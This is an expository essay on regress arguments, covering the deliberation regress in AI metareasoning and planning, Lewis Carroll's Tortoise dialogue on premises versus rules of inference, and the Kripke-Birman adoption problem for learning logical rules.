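# Regress arguments about rules, inference and practical knowledge, and what they imply for artificial agents

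## Deciding how to decide, and the form of a regress argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member and no last one, where each member leads in some way to the next. The counting numbers form such a series, so a regress is not by itself an objection to anything. A regress argument tries to show that a supposed requirement is false because meeting it once would require meeting it infinitely many times. Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote the *Alice* books, gave an argument of this kind about drawing conclusions, Ludwig Wittgenstein gave one about applying rules, and Gilbert Ryle gave one about acting intelligently. A fourth, about making decisions, is the easiest to quantify. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ran into it in practice because their machines have to stop thinking at some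 point.

### Thinking that costs time

A rover on Mars has to decide what to do about an approaching sandstorm. Running its planning program for longer will normally improve the decision, but it also drains power, and a rover that plans for too long gets caught in the storm. The rover therefore also has to decide how long to plan. This example comes from Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*. Metareasoning is reasoning about how much to reason and in what way.

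Deciding how to divide thinking time can be hard even when the agent knows exactly how much its thinking will help. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) imagine a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities overnight and can predict perfectly how much each hour of computing will save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third city, so one more hour changes the whole plan. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this allocation problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method solves every case without the time sometimes exploding as the problem grows.

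### The deliberation regress

Suppose someone turns good practice into a universal demand that before every decision there must be a decision about how to make it. The rover may not choose a shelter until it has decided how long to plan and by what method. That is also a decision, so the rover must first decide how to make it, and so on without end. This is the deliberation regress. The philosopher Hanti Lin states it in much the same way in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), and asks what makes it rational to stop, as everyone does in daily life.

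A numerical example helps show what is wrong with the demand. The usual test for further thinking is whether its expected benefit outweighs the resources it uses. *MetaCtrl* (2026), a paper on language models, applies this test at every point in a model's reasoning. Suppose a minute of thought improves a choice by 2 units and uses resources worth 0.5. The minute is worth spending, with a net gain of 1.5. But deciding to spend it also took thought, and so did deciding how to make that decision. The table counts the minute of thought as the first level and compares two assumptions about the levels above it.

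| Levels of thinking | Total cost at 0.5 per level | Net gain | Total cost if each level costs half the one before | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.9375 | 1.0625 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.96875 | 1.03125 |
| Without end | No limit | No limit to the loss | 1 | 1 |

If each level of metareasoning uses 0.5 units, four levels use up the gain of 2 units and a fifth makes thinking a loss. If each level instead uses half as much as the one before, the sum 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … never exceeds 1, and the agent comes out ahead by at least 1 unit however many levels it goes through. So the resources that metareasoning uses are not enough on their own to defeat the demand for it at every level.

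The agent still cannot begin, because the minute of thought has to wait for the decision to have it, that decision has to wait for the one above it, and there is no top level. Making each level faster as well as less demanding doesn't help. Suppose the thought takes a minute, the decision before it half a minute, the one before that a quarter, and so on, so that the whole series fits into two minutes. (The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses the same arithmetic to fit an endless series of past events into two minutes, and adds that there is some reason to believe in a shortest time in which anything can change, which would rule the series out.) At any moment after the start of the two minutes, however early, the agent has already made infinitely many decisions, and none of them was the first. Making thinking less demanding removes the problem of effort, but not the separate problem of order.

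A regress of choices makes choosing impossible only if each choice requires an earlier one. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021), a paper on game theory, describes a regress that runs forward instead. The player either takes an action or performs a computation, and after the computation chooses again between taking the result and computing further. The player may delay acting by computing forever, but can also act at the very first choice.

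### How AI researchers stated it

In 2015, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues described the rover's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model that lists the states of the world, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one state to another, and the costs. The planner is a program that runs one instruction at a time, and the agent can pause it to read off a recommended action. At each step, the agent either takes that action or lets the planner run for one more instruction while the storm comes closer. The metareasoning problem is another Markov decision process, whose states pair a state of the world with a state of the planner.

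Their main result is that solving this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to the end, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the planner's own running time. (This does not conflict with Conitzer and Sandholm, who measure difficulty against the length of the problem's description.) Lin, Kolobov and colleagues explain why this result is less useful than it sounds. Their proof constructs the larger problem by running the planner until it halts and recording every state it passes through, so an agent that followed the proof would finish planning before deciding whether to plan. Metareasoning also takes time that the agent could have spent on planning. Deciding how to divide the time between them is a further problem, called meta-metareasoning, which leads to "an unbounded nested sequence of ever-costlier reasoning problems".

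Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive the regress in three lines of algebra. A perfectly rational agent picks the policy π with the highest utility U(π). If finding that policy takes too many resources, the agent can try to maximise U(π) − C(π) instead, where C(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. But this difference is just another function to maximise, U′(π), with new evaluation costs C′(π) that the agent has left out. Subtracting those costs creates the same problem again. They add that the problem at the higher level is typically harder than the one below.

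Both groups found a way to stop the regress. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues have their agent compare the expected cost of acting now with that of thinking for one more step, assuming it will not think again after that. The assumption is false because the agent repeats the comparison at every step, but their programs still performed well. In Ortega and colleagues' approach, something outside the agent stops it. The agent tries to maximise U until it runs out of resources, at a moment it could not foresee, and then commits to the best policy it has found. An observer could describe the agent as trading utility against the cost of thinking, though it never calculates that trade-off.

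Earlier papers made similar proposals. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that optimising the computations behind each decision is seldom useful, because optimising also takes time, and that designers should look for the best program a given machine can run. *Defeasible Decisions*, an older AI paper put online in 2013, calls the question of when one has thought enough "Hamlet's problem", and avoids the regress by accepting a less than optimal choice at the highest level.

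All of these are regresses of optimality. They are a problem for an agent that tries to take every cost of its own thinking into account, and Ortega and colleagues explicitly say that agents may still use metareasoning. The demand that every decision be preceded by another decision is stricter, and even an agent that accepts a mediocre choice cannot meet it.

Engineers have continued to build metareasoning systems. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Meta in which a language model acts as controller and assigns work to other model calls. In each round the controller updates its account of progress, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns the work. The controller's own calls count against the same budget. With a budget of 100 calls on three reasoning benchmarks, the system beat a simpler agent that chooses each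 action in a single call by an average of 3.6 to 4.2 points, though the comparison does not separate the extra deliberation from other differences between the two agents, such as how they use memory. At small budgets the overhead can make results worse, much as in the table. The four stages of each round are fixed in advance, and no further stage decides whether to run them.

### The general form

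A proposition is what a declarative sentence states, the sort of thing that can be true or false, and a premise is a proposition that an argument starts from. Where the regress concerns something that agents do, the premises are these:

1. Every act of a certain kind needs a prior act to guide it.
2. The guiding act is of the same kind.
3. The agent must complete the guiding act before starting the act it guides.
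4. No finite agent completes an infinite series of acts.
5. Finite agents do perform acts of this kind.

The five premises cannot all be true. Any act that premise 5 supplies must come after a guiding act (premise 1), which itself needs guidance (premise 2). The series cannot loop back on itself, because premise 3 would then require an act to be over before it began. So the agent must already have completed an infinite series, which premise 4 rules out. Deriving this contradiction relies on rules of inference, but they are not listed as premises because they are permissions to pass from certain statements to another.

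Not every endless series causes this problem. If it is true that snow is white, then it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on without end, but this series is harmless. Maurin (2007), in *Infinite Regress*, attributes the difference to the direction of dependence. Each later truth depends on the first, and the first depends only on the snow. In a vicious regress, each step depends on the next, which must be completed before it, so the first act never happens.

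Philosophers disagree about whether backward dependence is enough to make an infinite series vicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports an example from Graham Priest, in which each object in an infinite row is active only because the one before it activates it. Priest argues that all of them could be active, and that each one's activity would have an explanation, even if nothing explained why the whole row was active rather than idle. Nolan, in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, holds that regresses can be vicious for several different kinds of reason. Most of this dispute doesn't affect the deliberation regress, because that regress concerns tasks that somebody has to carry out, and the rover was switched on at a particular time. Maurin would go further and call the regress here only a symptom of the real problem, which is that a requirement such as "every action requires an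 intention" conflicts with there being only finitely many intentions. That seems right, but the argument still works because it needs only that conflict.

Rejecting premise 5 would mean accepting that nobody has ever decided anything. Rejecting premise 4 would require an agent with no limit on how quickly it can decide, and even that agent would have no first decision. Premise 3 is easier to doubt. Perhaps a person who decides well need only be able to say how she decided if someone asks. The series would then consist of answers she could give later, and it would be as harmless as the one about snow. Premise 2 fails wherever something other than a decision settles how long to think, as when a flat battery ends an agent's deliberation.

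Most people reject premise 1. They give up less by doing so than it may seem, because the argument shows only that the premise can't hold for every decision. Agents can still decide how to make a great many of their decisions, as long as at some point they act without first deciding how to decide.

What they rely on at that point is usually called a disposition or a competence. A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions, as salt tends to dissolve in water. A competence is a disposition to perform well, and its exercise, unlike salt's dissolving, can be correct or mistaken. A chess player who moves without deliberating, for example, can blunder. The usual answer to the regress is that a competence takes over when deliberation ends. The argument establishes less than that, because any disposition to stop deliberating would end the regress. A rover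 that always plans for ten seconds and then moves has escaped it, whether or not ten seconds was a sensible time to spend.

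## Carroll's Tortoise: why a rule of inference cannot be just another premise

Requiring one more step before every step also causes trouble in logic, where the steps are inferences, or conclusions drawn from premises. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a three-page dialogue published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, is about a reasoner who always wants one more premise written down before drawing the conclusion. Its two characters come from Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher who argued that Achilles could never catch a tortoise with a head start because he would first have to cover an endless series of distances. The dialogue begins after Achilles has caught the tortoise and sat down on its back.

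### The dialogue

The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down part of the first proof in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry. In slightly modernised wording, it runs:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then describes two readers who don't yet accept Z. One accepts that if A and B are true, Z must be true, but doesn't accept A and B. The other accepts A and B, but doesn't accept that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles agrees that neither reader is yet logically required to accept Z. This seems to conflict with what he first agreed to, since the second reader accepts A and B.

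The Tortoise now asks Achilles to treat it as the second reader and to force it, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept the statement that this reader lacks, which they call C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C once Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles says that the Tortoise must now accept Z, because Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that "if A, B and C are true, Z must be true" is another conditional, which somebody might fail to see, and accepts it as D once Achilles has written it down. Achilles declares that Logic will now force the Tortoise to accept Z. "Whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down," the Tortoise answers, and has him add E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

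| Already accepted | Next hypothetical | Simple statements in it when written out in full |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | C: if A and B are true, Z must be true | 3 |
| A, B, C | D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true | 6 |
| A, B, C, D | E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true | 12 |

The last column counts the occurrences of A, B and Z after one spells out what C and D stand for. The number doubles with each new hypothetical, so the tenth would contain 1,536 of them. The Tortoise had promised a race-course on which each distance is longer than the one before, whereas Zeno's distances shrink. Shorter hypotheticals wouldn't help Achilles, because each one he adds gives him a new set of premises from which he still has to infer Z.

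The Tortoise grants A, B and every hypothetical that Achilles writes down, and refuses only to infer Z. It never claims that Z is false or that the argument is invalid. Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, finds it striking that the Tortoise accepts C, even as a logical truth, but makes its acceptance conditional on having C as a further premise.

### Premises and rules

Achilles keeps adding premises to a list when he needs a way to derive a statement that isn't on it. A formal system of logic normally has some starting statements, called axioms, and some rules of inference. Without the rules, you can derive only the statements already on the list. Achilles could add C and a million further hypotheticals and still be unable to derive Z.

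Achilles could get from A and B to Z with two rules. Universal instantiation permits passing from "everything is F" to "this thing is F", and so from A to the statement that if these two sides are equal to the same thing, they are equal to each other. Modus ponens permits passing from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", and so from that statement and B to Z. Neither step uses C. Achilles could instead join A and B into the single statement "A and B" and apply modus ponens to that and C, but he would still need two rules, one for joining the statements and modus ponens.

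The argument also does not need C to be valid. An argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. A and B already exclude every case in which Z is false, so adding C excludes no further cases. Adding a conditional can, however, make an invalid argument valid. *Reasoning and Presuppositions* (Pavese 2021) gives the example "Mary is English. Therefore, she is brave." Adding the premise that Mary is brave if she is English makes this argument valid, but the conclusion is then only as credible as that premise. People often leave out premises of this kind, and it is reasonable to ask for them, but the Tortoise asks for one when the argument is already valid.

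"If P then Q" is a statement. It is true or false, and a speaker can deny it, suppose it for the sake of argument or put it inside a longer statement. Modus ponens is a rule that permits inferring Q from P and "If P then Q". The rule is reliable, in that it never leads from truths to a falsehood, but it isn't itself true or false.

The deduction theorem makes a rule of inference easy to confuse with a conditional premise. According to the theorem, which holds for the usual systems of logic, if one can derive Q by assuming P, then one can derive "if P then Q" without assuming P. So every valid argument has a matching conditional that is true by logic alone, and C is the one that matches the argument from A and B to Z. Marion and Okada, in *Making Rules Explicit and Following Them*, give the match for modus ponens itself: the rule holds if and only if "if P, and if P then Q, then Q" is logically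 true. But getting from a conditional back to an inference requires modus ponens, the rule that allows one to derive Q from P and "if P then Q". In a system without any rules, one could have the conditional as an axiom, add P, and still be unable to derive Q.

Logicians can do without axioms more easily than without rules. As Marion and Okada explain, the logician Gerhard Gentzen built systems that use rules in place of axioms, and the logical truths follow as a by-product. A system with axioms but no rules cannot prove anything new.

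### What Carroll meant, and his first readers

Carroll was a professional mathematician who held a lectureship at Christ Church, Oxford, for 25 years, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis Carroll*. The dialogue belongs to a period of serious work on logic after he gave up that post, according to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Moktefi and Abeles, 2016), a journal issue named after it. From 1892 to 1894 he was in a dispute with John Cook Wilson, Oxford's professor of logic. In an 1894 piece in *The (almost really) Complete Works of Lewis Carroll*, two characters, Nemo and Outis, argue over whether two hypotheticals with the same if-part can both be true when their then-parts contradict each other. Outis thinks they can, and most logicians today would agree, because both can be true if the if-part is false.

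Carroll's only known comments on the purpose of the Tortoise dialogue are in his letters to G. F. Stout, the editor of *Mind*. Engel quotes one sentence, in which Carroll explains that his paradox depends on the fact that, in a hypothetical, the truth of the protasis (the if-part), the truth of the apodosis (the then-part) and the validity of the sequence are "three distinct propositions". Engel takes Carroll to be distinguishing a premise from a rule. That seems to read too much into the sentence, because Carroll doesn't mention rules and calls the validity of the sequence a *proposition*, which is how the Tortoise treats it. The sentence does support the view that Carroll thought a person could accept A and B without yet accepting C.

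Nobody published a reply while Carroll was alive. The now standard diagnosis is that a rule added as a premise has no effect. Marion and Okada find it in Cook Wilson's writings (published in 1926) and in those of the philosopher Bernard Bolzano, who wrote long before Carroll. Bertrand Russell gave a related answer in 1903. Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll's regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, quotes him as saying that the paradox calls for the notion of "therefore", which differs from that of "implies". A speaker who says "it rained, therefore they cancelled the match" asserts that it rained and that they cancelled, while one who says "if it rained, they cancelled the match" asserts neither.

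Russell had trouble making this precise, and Engel reports Michael Dummett's explanation of why. The proposition P must be the same on its own as it is inside "if P then Q", or modus ponens wouldn't be valid. But if there were no difference between the two occurrences, the argument "P; if P then Q; therefore Q" would be the same as the conditional "if P, and if P then Q, then Q". Dummett credits the logician Gottlob Frege with the solution. The thought is the same in both places, but the speaker puts it forward as true only where P stands alone.

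Gilbert Ryle concluded from Carroll's puzzle that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something, and he compared such a rule to a ticket that entitles its holder to travel to the conclusion. Peter Geach objected that a valid argument needs neither an extra premise nor a ticket. Geach is right about validity, which doesn't depend on anyone drawing the conclusion. But drawing the conclusion requires an ability, and Pavese complains that the standard diagnosis of the puzzle, that arguments aren't conditionals, doesn't explain how anyone manages to give an argument.

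### Understanding, justification and the force of logic

Engel separates four problems that philosophers have found in the story. One is what a valid inference is, which the distinction between premises and rules largely answers. The others are what it takes to understand a rule, what justifies a rule, and what leads a reasoner to draw a conclusion.

Engel quotes Max Black, who held that "accepting P and 'if P then Q' but not Q" describes nothing at all. D. G. Brown similarly thought that a man who knows that P and can't see that Q shows that he doesn't know that if P, then Q. On this view, the Tortoise either doesn't understand the word "if" or is pretending. The view has some plausibility, because it would be odd to say that a child understood "if" when the child had never drawn a conclusion from an if-statement. But it is too strong as a claim about every case. A tired person can miss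 an obvious consequence, and Engel imagines someone who has sworn to his mother that he will never believe Q.

William Wisdom published a short paper on the regress in 1974. Rapaport (2010), in *Lewis Carroll on Argument Validity*, reports that the computer scientist Peter Scott thought it proved only that it may be unclear what accepting "A implies B" as a premise means. If accepting C includes being ready to infer Z from A and B, then the Tortoise hasn't accepted C, whatever it says, and there is no reason to go on to D. If accepting C only means counting it as true, then the Tortoise can accept C, D and E without ever getting to Z. Achilles gains nothing in either case by writing down more premises.

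According to Rapaport, Wisdom concluded that rules of inference can't be premises and that no further argument can justify modus ponens, so its justification has to come from truth tables. In the truth table for "if P then Q", the conditional is false only when P is true and Q is false, so whenever P and the conditional are both true, Q is true as well. This is a good reason to trust modus ponens, but only for someone who can already reason. To apply the table, one has to think that Q is true whenever P and the conditional are, that both are true here, and that Q is therefore true. This reasoning again uses universal instantiation and modus ponens.

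W. V. Quine had used Carroll's regress in much this way in 1936, against Rudolf Carnap's view that logic rests on conventions. Suppose people adopt the general convention that whenever three statements have the forms P, "if P then Q" and Q, the first two imply the third. To apply this convention to three particular statements, they have to reason from the general case to the particular one, so they already need the logic that the convention was supposed to create.

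Some philosophers think that we can be justified in relying on logical laws despite this circle. Dummett, on Engel's account, thought that some laws justify themselves, provided that the rules for the logical word involved are in harmony. Roughly, this means that one can infer no more from a statement containing the word than one needed to establish it. "If" meets this condition, because one establishes "if P then Q" by deriving Q from P, and modus ponens allows exactly that step. Pavese thinks that people can be justified in believing that certain patterns hold without having inferred it from anything else. Most philosophers working on the subject have concluded that the justification can't be internalist, meaning roughly that it can't depend on reasons the thinker is aware of. But Besson (2021), in *Carroll's Regress, Guidance and Explicit Representation*, argues that internalist accounts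 are not open to the regress and that the usual alternatives are inadequate.

Suppose that the Tortoise understands C and has a good justification for modus ponens. It agrees that A and B imply Z, and that anyone with good reason to believe A and B would be reasonable to believe Z. Engel points out that the Tortoise still might not believe Z. Simon Blackburn (1995) compares this with a decision over lunch. Someone who prefers lettuce to souvlaki, and must now choose, can add that it is right, rational and desirable to prefer lettuce, and still not choose. Blackburn concluded that deliberation ends in action only because of "a brute extra" that facts and reasons do not control. For inference, this extra would most plausibly be a habit.

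Engel rejects this answer, because a habit would explain why people infer as they do but not why they are right to. He also shows why adding the word "ought" won't persuade the Tortoise. Logic at most requires that *if* you believe P and "if P then Q", you believe Q. It doesn't follow that you ought to believe Q, since Q might be absurd, and then it would be more sensible to give up P. Engel ends up wanting inference to be both "blind", in that the reasoner needs no belief about the rule, and an exercise of a rational capacity. In that paper he isn't satisfied with any of the usual theories of how this is possible.

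### Attitudes, presuppositions and self-citing rules

If no amount of believing gets the Tortoise to Z, perhaps knowing modus ponens doesn't consist in believing anything. Logical expressivists hold that it is a pro-attitude, roughly being in favour of drawing a certain type of conclusion from certain types of premises. One of their main arguments is that only this view escapes Carroll's regress. Besson (2019) rejects that argument in *Logical Expressivism and Carroll's Regress* and defends the view that knowledge of logic is a cognitive state. She compares the expressivists' argument with the argument in ethics that moral judgements must be something like desires because beliefs alone don't move anyone to act.

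The comparison suggests a reply. A smoker can know that she ought to stop and still not stop, and her failure doesn't show that she lacked the knowledge. Similarly, the Tortoise's failure to infer Z doesn't show that knowing modus ponens is something other than knowing a truth. It also isn't clear that the pro-attitude would lead the Tortoise to infer Z, since a Tortoise could be warmly in favour of people drawing conclusions by modus ponens and still not draw this one.

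Besson goes further in an earlier chapter, *Norms, reasons and reasoning* (2018), arguing that the regress shows nothing substantial about how knowing a logical principle connects with reasoning unless one adds contentious assumptions that people rarely defend. This seems right as a warning about drawing psychological lessons from the regress, but it doesn't affect the point about lists and rules, which requires no assumptions about minds.

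Pavese has a different account of what Achilles leaves off his list. Someone who says "it is the doctor who stole the tarts" takes for granted that somebody stole them, and so does someone who says "it isn't the doctor who stole the tarts". Linguists call this a presupposition. Pavese argues that "therefore" works in a similar way. A speaker who says "P, therefore Q" presupposes, but does not assert, that Q follows from P. Each time the Tortoise questions what Achilles is presupposing, Achilles adds it as a premise. But in giving the new argument he presupposes that Z follows from the larger set of premises, and the Tortoise questions that as well.

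Pavese illustrates the difference between a premise and a presupposition of this kind with a machine that dispenses balls. Where a ball comes out, and how fast, depends both on somebody putting a ball in at the top and on the slope of the chute, but the slope isn't another ball. The premises of an argument are like the balls, and the presupposition is like the slope.

Pavese argues that presuppositions don't start a regress of their own, because they don't combine with other statements as premises do. A new presupposition about the old one doesn't arise as long as the speaker leaves the old one in the background. This explains how ordinary arguments avoid Carroll's regress, and why the Tortoise is being uncooperative when it questions something that every competent speaker knows. But the evidence about "therefore" concerns arguments in words. Pavese extends the account to silent reasoning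 because, she argues, arguments can express reasoning and so must share its structure. This extension is plausible but less well supported. Her account mainly addresses how giving an argument is possible at all, which she separates from the question of how human minds do it.

Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, tries to stop the Tortoise at its first move. C is only about A and B, so the Tortoise can ask whether Z follows from A, B *and C*. Suppose Achilles instead writes down C′: if A and B and C′ are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise would next ask him to add that if A, B and C′ are true, Z must be true. But this is C′ itself, which the Tortoise has already accepted, so it can't also refuse to accept it.

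Conditionals that refer to themselves are dangerous, as Simchen acknowledges. Let C† be the statement "If A and B and C† are true, the moon is made of green cheese." Suppose A, B and C† are all true. Then the if-part of C† holds, so the moon is made of green cheese. This shows that if A, B and C† are true, the moon is made of green cheese, which is what C† states. We have therefore proved C† from no premises, and anyone who accepts A and B must accept that the moon is made of green cheese. This is a form of Curry's paradox, and it gives the Tortoise a respectable reason to refuse C′.

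Simchen repairs the argument by using two conditionals that refer to each other. The first is that if A, B and the second conditional are true, Z must be true, and the second is the same except that it refers to the first. This avoids the paradox, because if Z is replaced with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, one conditional can be true and the other false, and nothing follows about the moon. Simchen argues that if the Tortoise accepts both conditionals, it can't deny that Z follows from all four premises together, because whatever follows from some of them follows from all of them. But the repaired version requires more of the Tortoise than C′ did. The Tortoise hasn't already accepted the hypothetical about all four premises, so it has to work out that it is committed to it, and this Tortoise doesn't work out its commitments.

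A defender of the Tortoise can also reply that it accepts C′ as true but not as a guide to action. Simchen finds this mysterious. Accepting that a ship has a name, for example, is the same as treating it as having that name, and accepting that a licence is in force is the same as regarding the behaviour as licensed. But a licence permits a step without compelling anyone to take it. A driver can agree that she may turn right and still drive straight on, and the Tortoise can agree that it may conclude Z and still not do so. Simchen accepts that the Tortoise may fail to draw the conclusion, but thinks this is a fact about its psychology and doesn't threaten the rules of logic.

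In his own view, rules are representations of behaviour. A drawing of a machine can show how its parts move, but the drawing isn't one of the parts. Likewise, modus ponens describes a pattern in how people reason, and the pattern can exist without the rule being part of the reasoning.

### What the regress establishes

There is some historical evidence that people can reason by a rule that nobody has stated. Marion and Okada describe a passage in Plato's *Lesser Hippias* where Socrates gets Hippias to agree to a claim about arithmetic, then about geometry and astronomy. He then puts forward the general claim and challenges Hippias to find an exception. Socrates and Hippias were already following a rule that Aristotle only later wrote down, which says that after enough cases an opponent must either grant the generalisation or produce a counterexample.

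Carroll's regress gives a reason why anyone who draws a conclusion from premises must rely on at least one rule that isn't among those premises. (On Simchen's view, it would be better to say that they must take at least one step that no premise can replace.) It doesn't follow that there is one particular rule everyone must rely on. Someone could read "if P then Q" as "either not P, or Q", and get from P to Q by ruling out the first option, without a separate rule of modus ponens. A rule that a reasoner relies on in one argument can also be a premise in another, as long as she relies on some other rule there.

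The regress also leaves open what relying on a rule consists in. It might be a habit, a pro-attitude, a presupposition or the competence that Ryle had in mind. It takes more than getting from A and B to Z without a further premise, because a parrot could learn to say Z whenever it heard A and B, and few people would call that an inference.

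## Whether a rule of inference can be learned by being told it

In 1974, in a seminar at Princeton and a lecture at Pittsburgh, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that stating one of the most basic rules of logic to someone who has never used it can't teach them to use it. Unlike the Tortoise, who refuses to draw a conclusion that any competent reasoner would draw, such a pupil might be willing to draw it.

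Kripke was arguing against Quine, who by 1951 held that we could revise the laws of logic on empirical grounds, as we revise physics. Hilary Putnam had applied the idea in 1968, when he proposed giving up the distributive laws for "and" and "or" because of quantum mechanics. In the Pittsburgh lecture, which *Mind* published fifty years later as *The Question of Logic* (Kripke, 2024), Kripke objects that nobody can adopt the laws of logic as hypotheses and then work out what follows from them, because working out what follows already takes logic.

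Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, developed the argument in a 2015 dissertation and named it the adoption problem. She argues that a person who already infers in accordance with one of these basic principles has nothing to adopt, and that a person who doesn't cannot adopt it. In a 2024 paper, whose abstract is on PhilPeople, she divides adoption into two phases. The person first accepts the principle, and then begins to infer in accordance with it *because* of having accepted it. Someone who reasons correctly only because of a pill therefore hasn't adopted the principle, and neither has someone who picked up the way of reasoning from other people without ever considering a statement of it. Kripke and Birman don't deny that people learn ways of reasoning from others like this.

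### Harry

Birman's example is a man named Harry, who has never used universal instantiation. In Nava's (2025) version, from *Adopting an Inference Rule* (forthcoming in *Mind*), Harry accepts on someone's word that all universal claims entail their instances. He also accepts that all the animals in the film *Madagascar* talk. To conclude that Alex the lion talks, he would need to reason roughly as follows.

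| Line | Statement | How Harry could get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All universal claims entail each of their instances. | His teacher tells him. |
| 2 | All the animals in the film talk. | His teacher tells him. |
| 3 | Line 2 is a universal claim. | He can see this by looking at it. |
| 4 | Line 2 entails each of its instances. | From 1 and 3, by universal instantiation |
| 5 | "Alex talks" is an instance of line 2. | He knows that Alex is one of the animals. |
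| 6 | Line 2 entails that Alex talks. | From 4 and 5, by universal instantiation |
| 7 | Alex talks. | From 2 and 6, by modus ponens |

(Strictly, lines 4 and 6 combine universal instantiation with modus ponens, because "all ravens are black" means that everything is black if it is a raven. Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, a survey of the debate, treat such a step as a single one, and the table does the same.)

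Harry gets stuck at line 4. To reach it, he has to apply line 1, which is about all universal claims, to one of them. That is a step from a general claim to an instance, the only kind of step he can't take. If his teacher gives him line 4, he gets stuck at line 6 for the same reason. If she gives him line 6 as well, he can reach the conclusion, provided he can use modus ponens. But then he hasn't used line 1, and he will be stuck again when she asks about the next animal. If he could go straight from line 2 to line 7, he wouldn't have needed the lesson.

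A real person who heard line 1 might suddenly start drawing the right conclusions, but Fairbank and Hlobil explain why this wouldn't settle the matter. Kripke and Birman claim that no argument starts from what Harry accepts, uses only rules he can already use, and has Alex talking as its conclusion. This isn't a prediction about what would happen in someone's head. Anyone who thinks that hearing line 1 could rationally change how Harry reasons has to explain how this would differ from swallowing a pill that had the same effect.

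The same problem arises with modus ponens. Suppose a pupil can instantiate general claims but has never used modus ponens, and her teacher tells her that whenever P and "if P then Q" are true, Q is true. She believes that it is day, and that if it is day, it is light. By instantiating the rule, she learns that if both of these beliefs are true, then it is light. She agrees that both are true. But to conclude that it is light, she has to use modus ponens.

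Most rules of inference can be learned by being told them. Chudnoff's example, in *Reasoned Change in Logic*, is modus tollens, which permits inferring "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". A novice who already uses universal instantiation and modus ponens can apply a statement of this rule to "if time is money, cash is king" and "cash isn't king", and work out that time isn't money. Philosophers disagree about which rules can't be learned this way. According to Fairbank and Hlobil, Suki Finn limits them to universal instantiation and modus ponens, while another author adds the rule for joining two statements with "and".

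Harry's difficulty is circular, unlike Carroll's regress, which is an endless series of premises about particular statements. Harry's teacher adds one completely general premise, and Harry doesn't ask for more. He fails because he can't apply any general statement, including this premise, without already having the ability the premise describes. His case is closer to Quine's own 1936 argument that people would need logic to apply a general convention to particular statements. Kripke thought the same objection applied to Quine's later view.

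### Consulting a general insight

Paul Boghossian found a similar circle in 2003 in a theory about people who can already reason. On this theory, you are justified in drawing a conclusion only if you can know, by reflection alone, that your premises give you a good reason to believe it. Laurence BonJour had proposed that we know such things by rational insight, an immediate grasp that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Boghossian thought it implausible that we have a separate insight for every inference. The insight would have to be into something general, such as the validity of modus ponens. To use it in a particular case, as Besson (2019) quotes him in *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning*, a thinker would have to reason like this:

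- Any inference of the modus ponens form is valid.
- This inference has that form.
- So this inference is valid.

This reasoning uses modus ponens (and, as Besson points out, universal instantiation). It can justify the original inference only if the thinker is already justified in using modus ponens, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

BonJour can reply that the insight doesn't have to be general, and his own examples are of particular inferences. If either David or Jennifer ate the last piece of cake, and Jennifer didn't, then anyone who understands these claims can see that David did, without thinking of a rule. John Cook Wilson, Carroll's old opponent, went further and held that we could never arrive at the general rule if we couldn't first see the truth in a particular inference. Besson suspects that Boghossian insists on general insights because he thinks that understanding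 "if" involves grasping its rules. That theory of meaning is contested, and without it the circularity doesn't arise. BonJour would still have to explain what it is to see that one thing follows from another, but that problem is separate from the circularity.

### Four theses that can't all be true

Fairbank and Hlobil restate the adoption problem as four theses that contradict one another. In simpler words than theirs:

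1. To adopt a rule rationally is to become able to infer by it, when one couldn't before, in virtue of accepting a statement of it.
2. This takes two inferences. The thinker first infers something from the statement, using it as a premise, and can then make an inference that the rule permits.
3. For some rules, the inference from the statement is an instance of that same rule.
4. It is possible to adopt any rule rationally.

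If theses 1 to 3 are true, a person adopting one of the rules in thesis 3 would have to use it before being able to use it, so thesis 4 is false. Kripke and Birman draw this conclusion. Anyone who wants to keep thesis 4 has to reject at least one of the other three.

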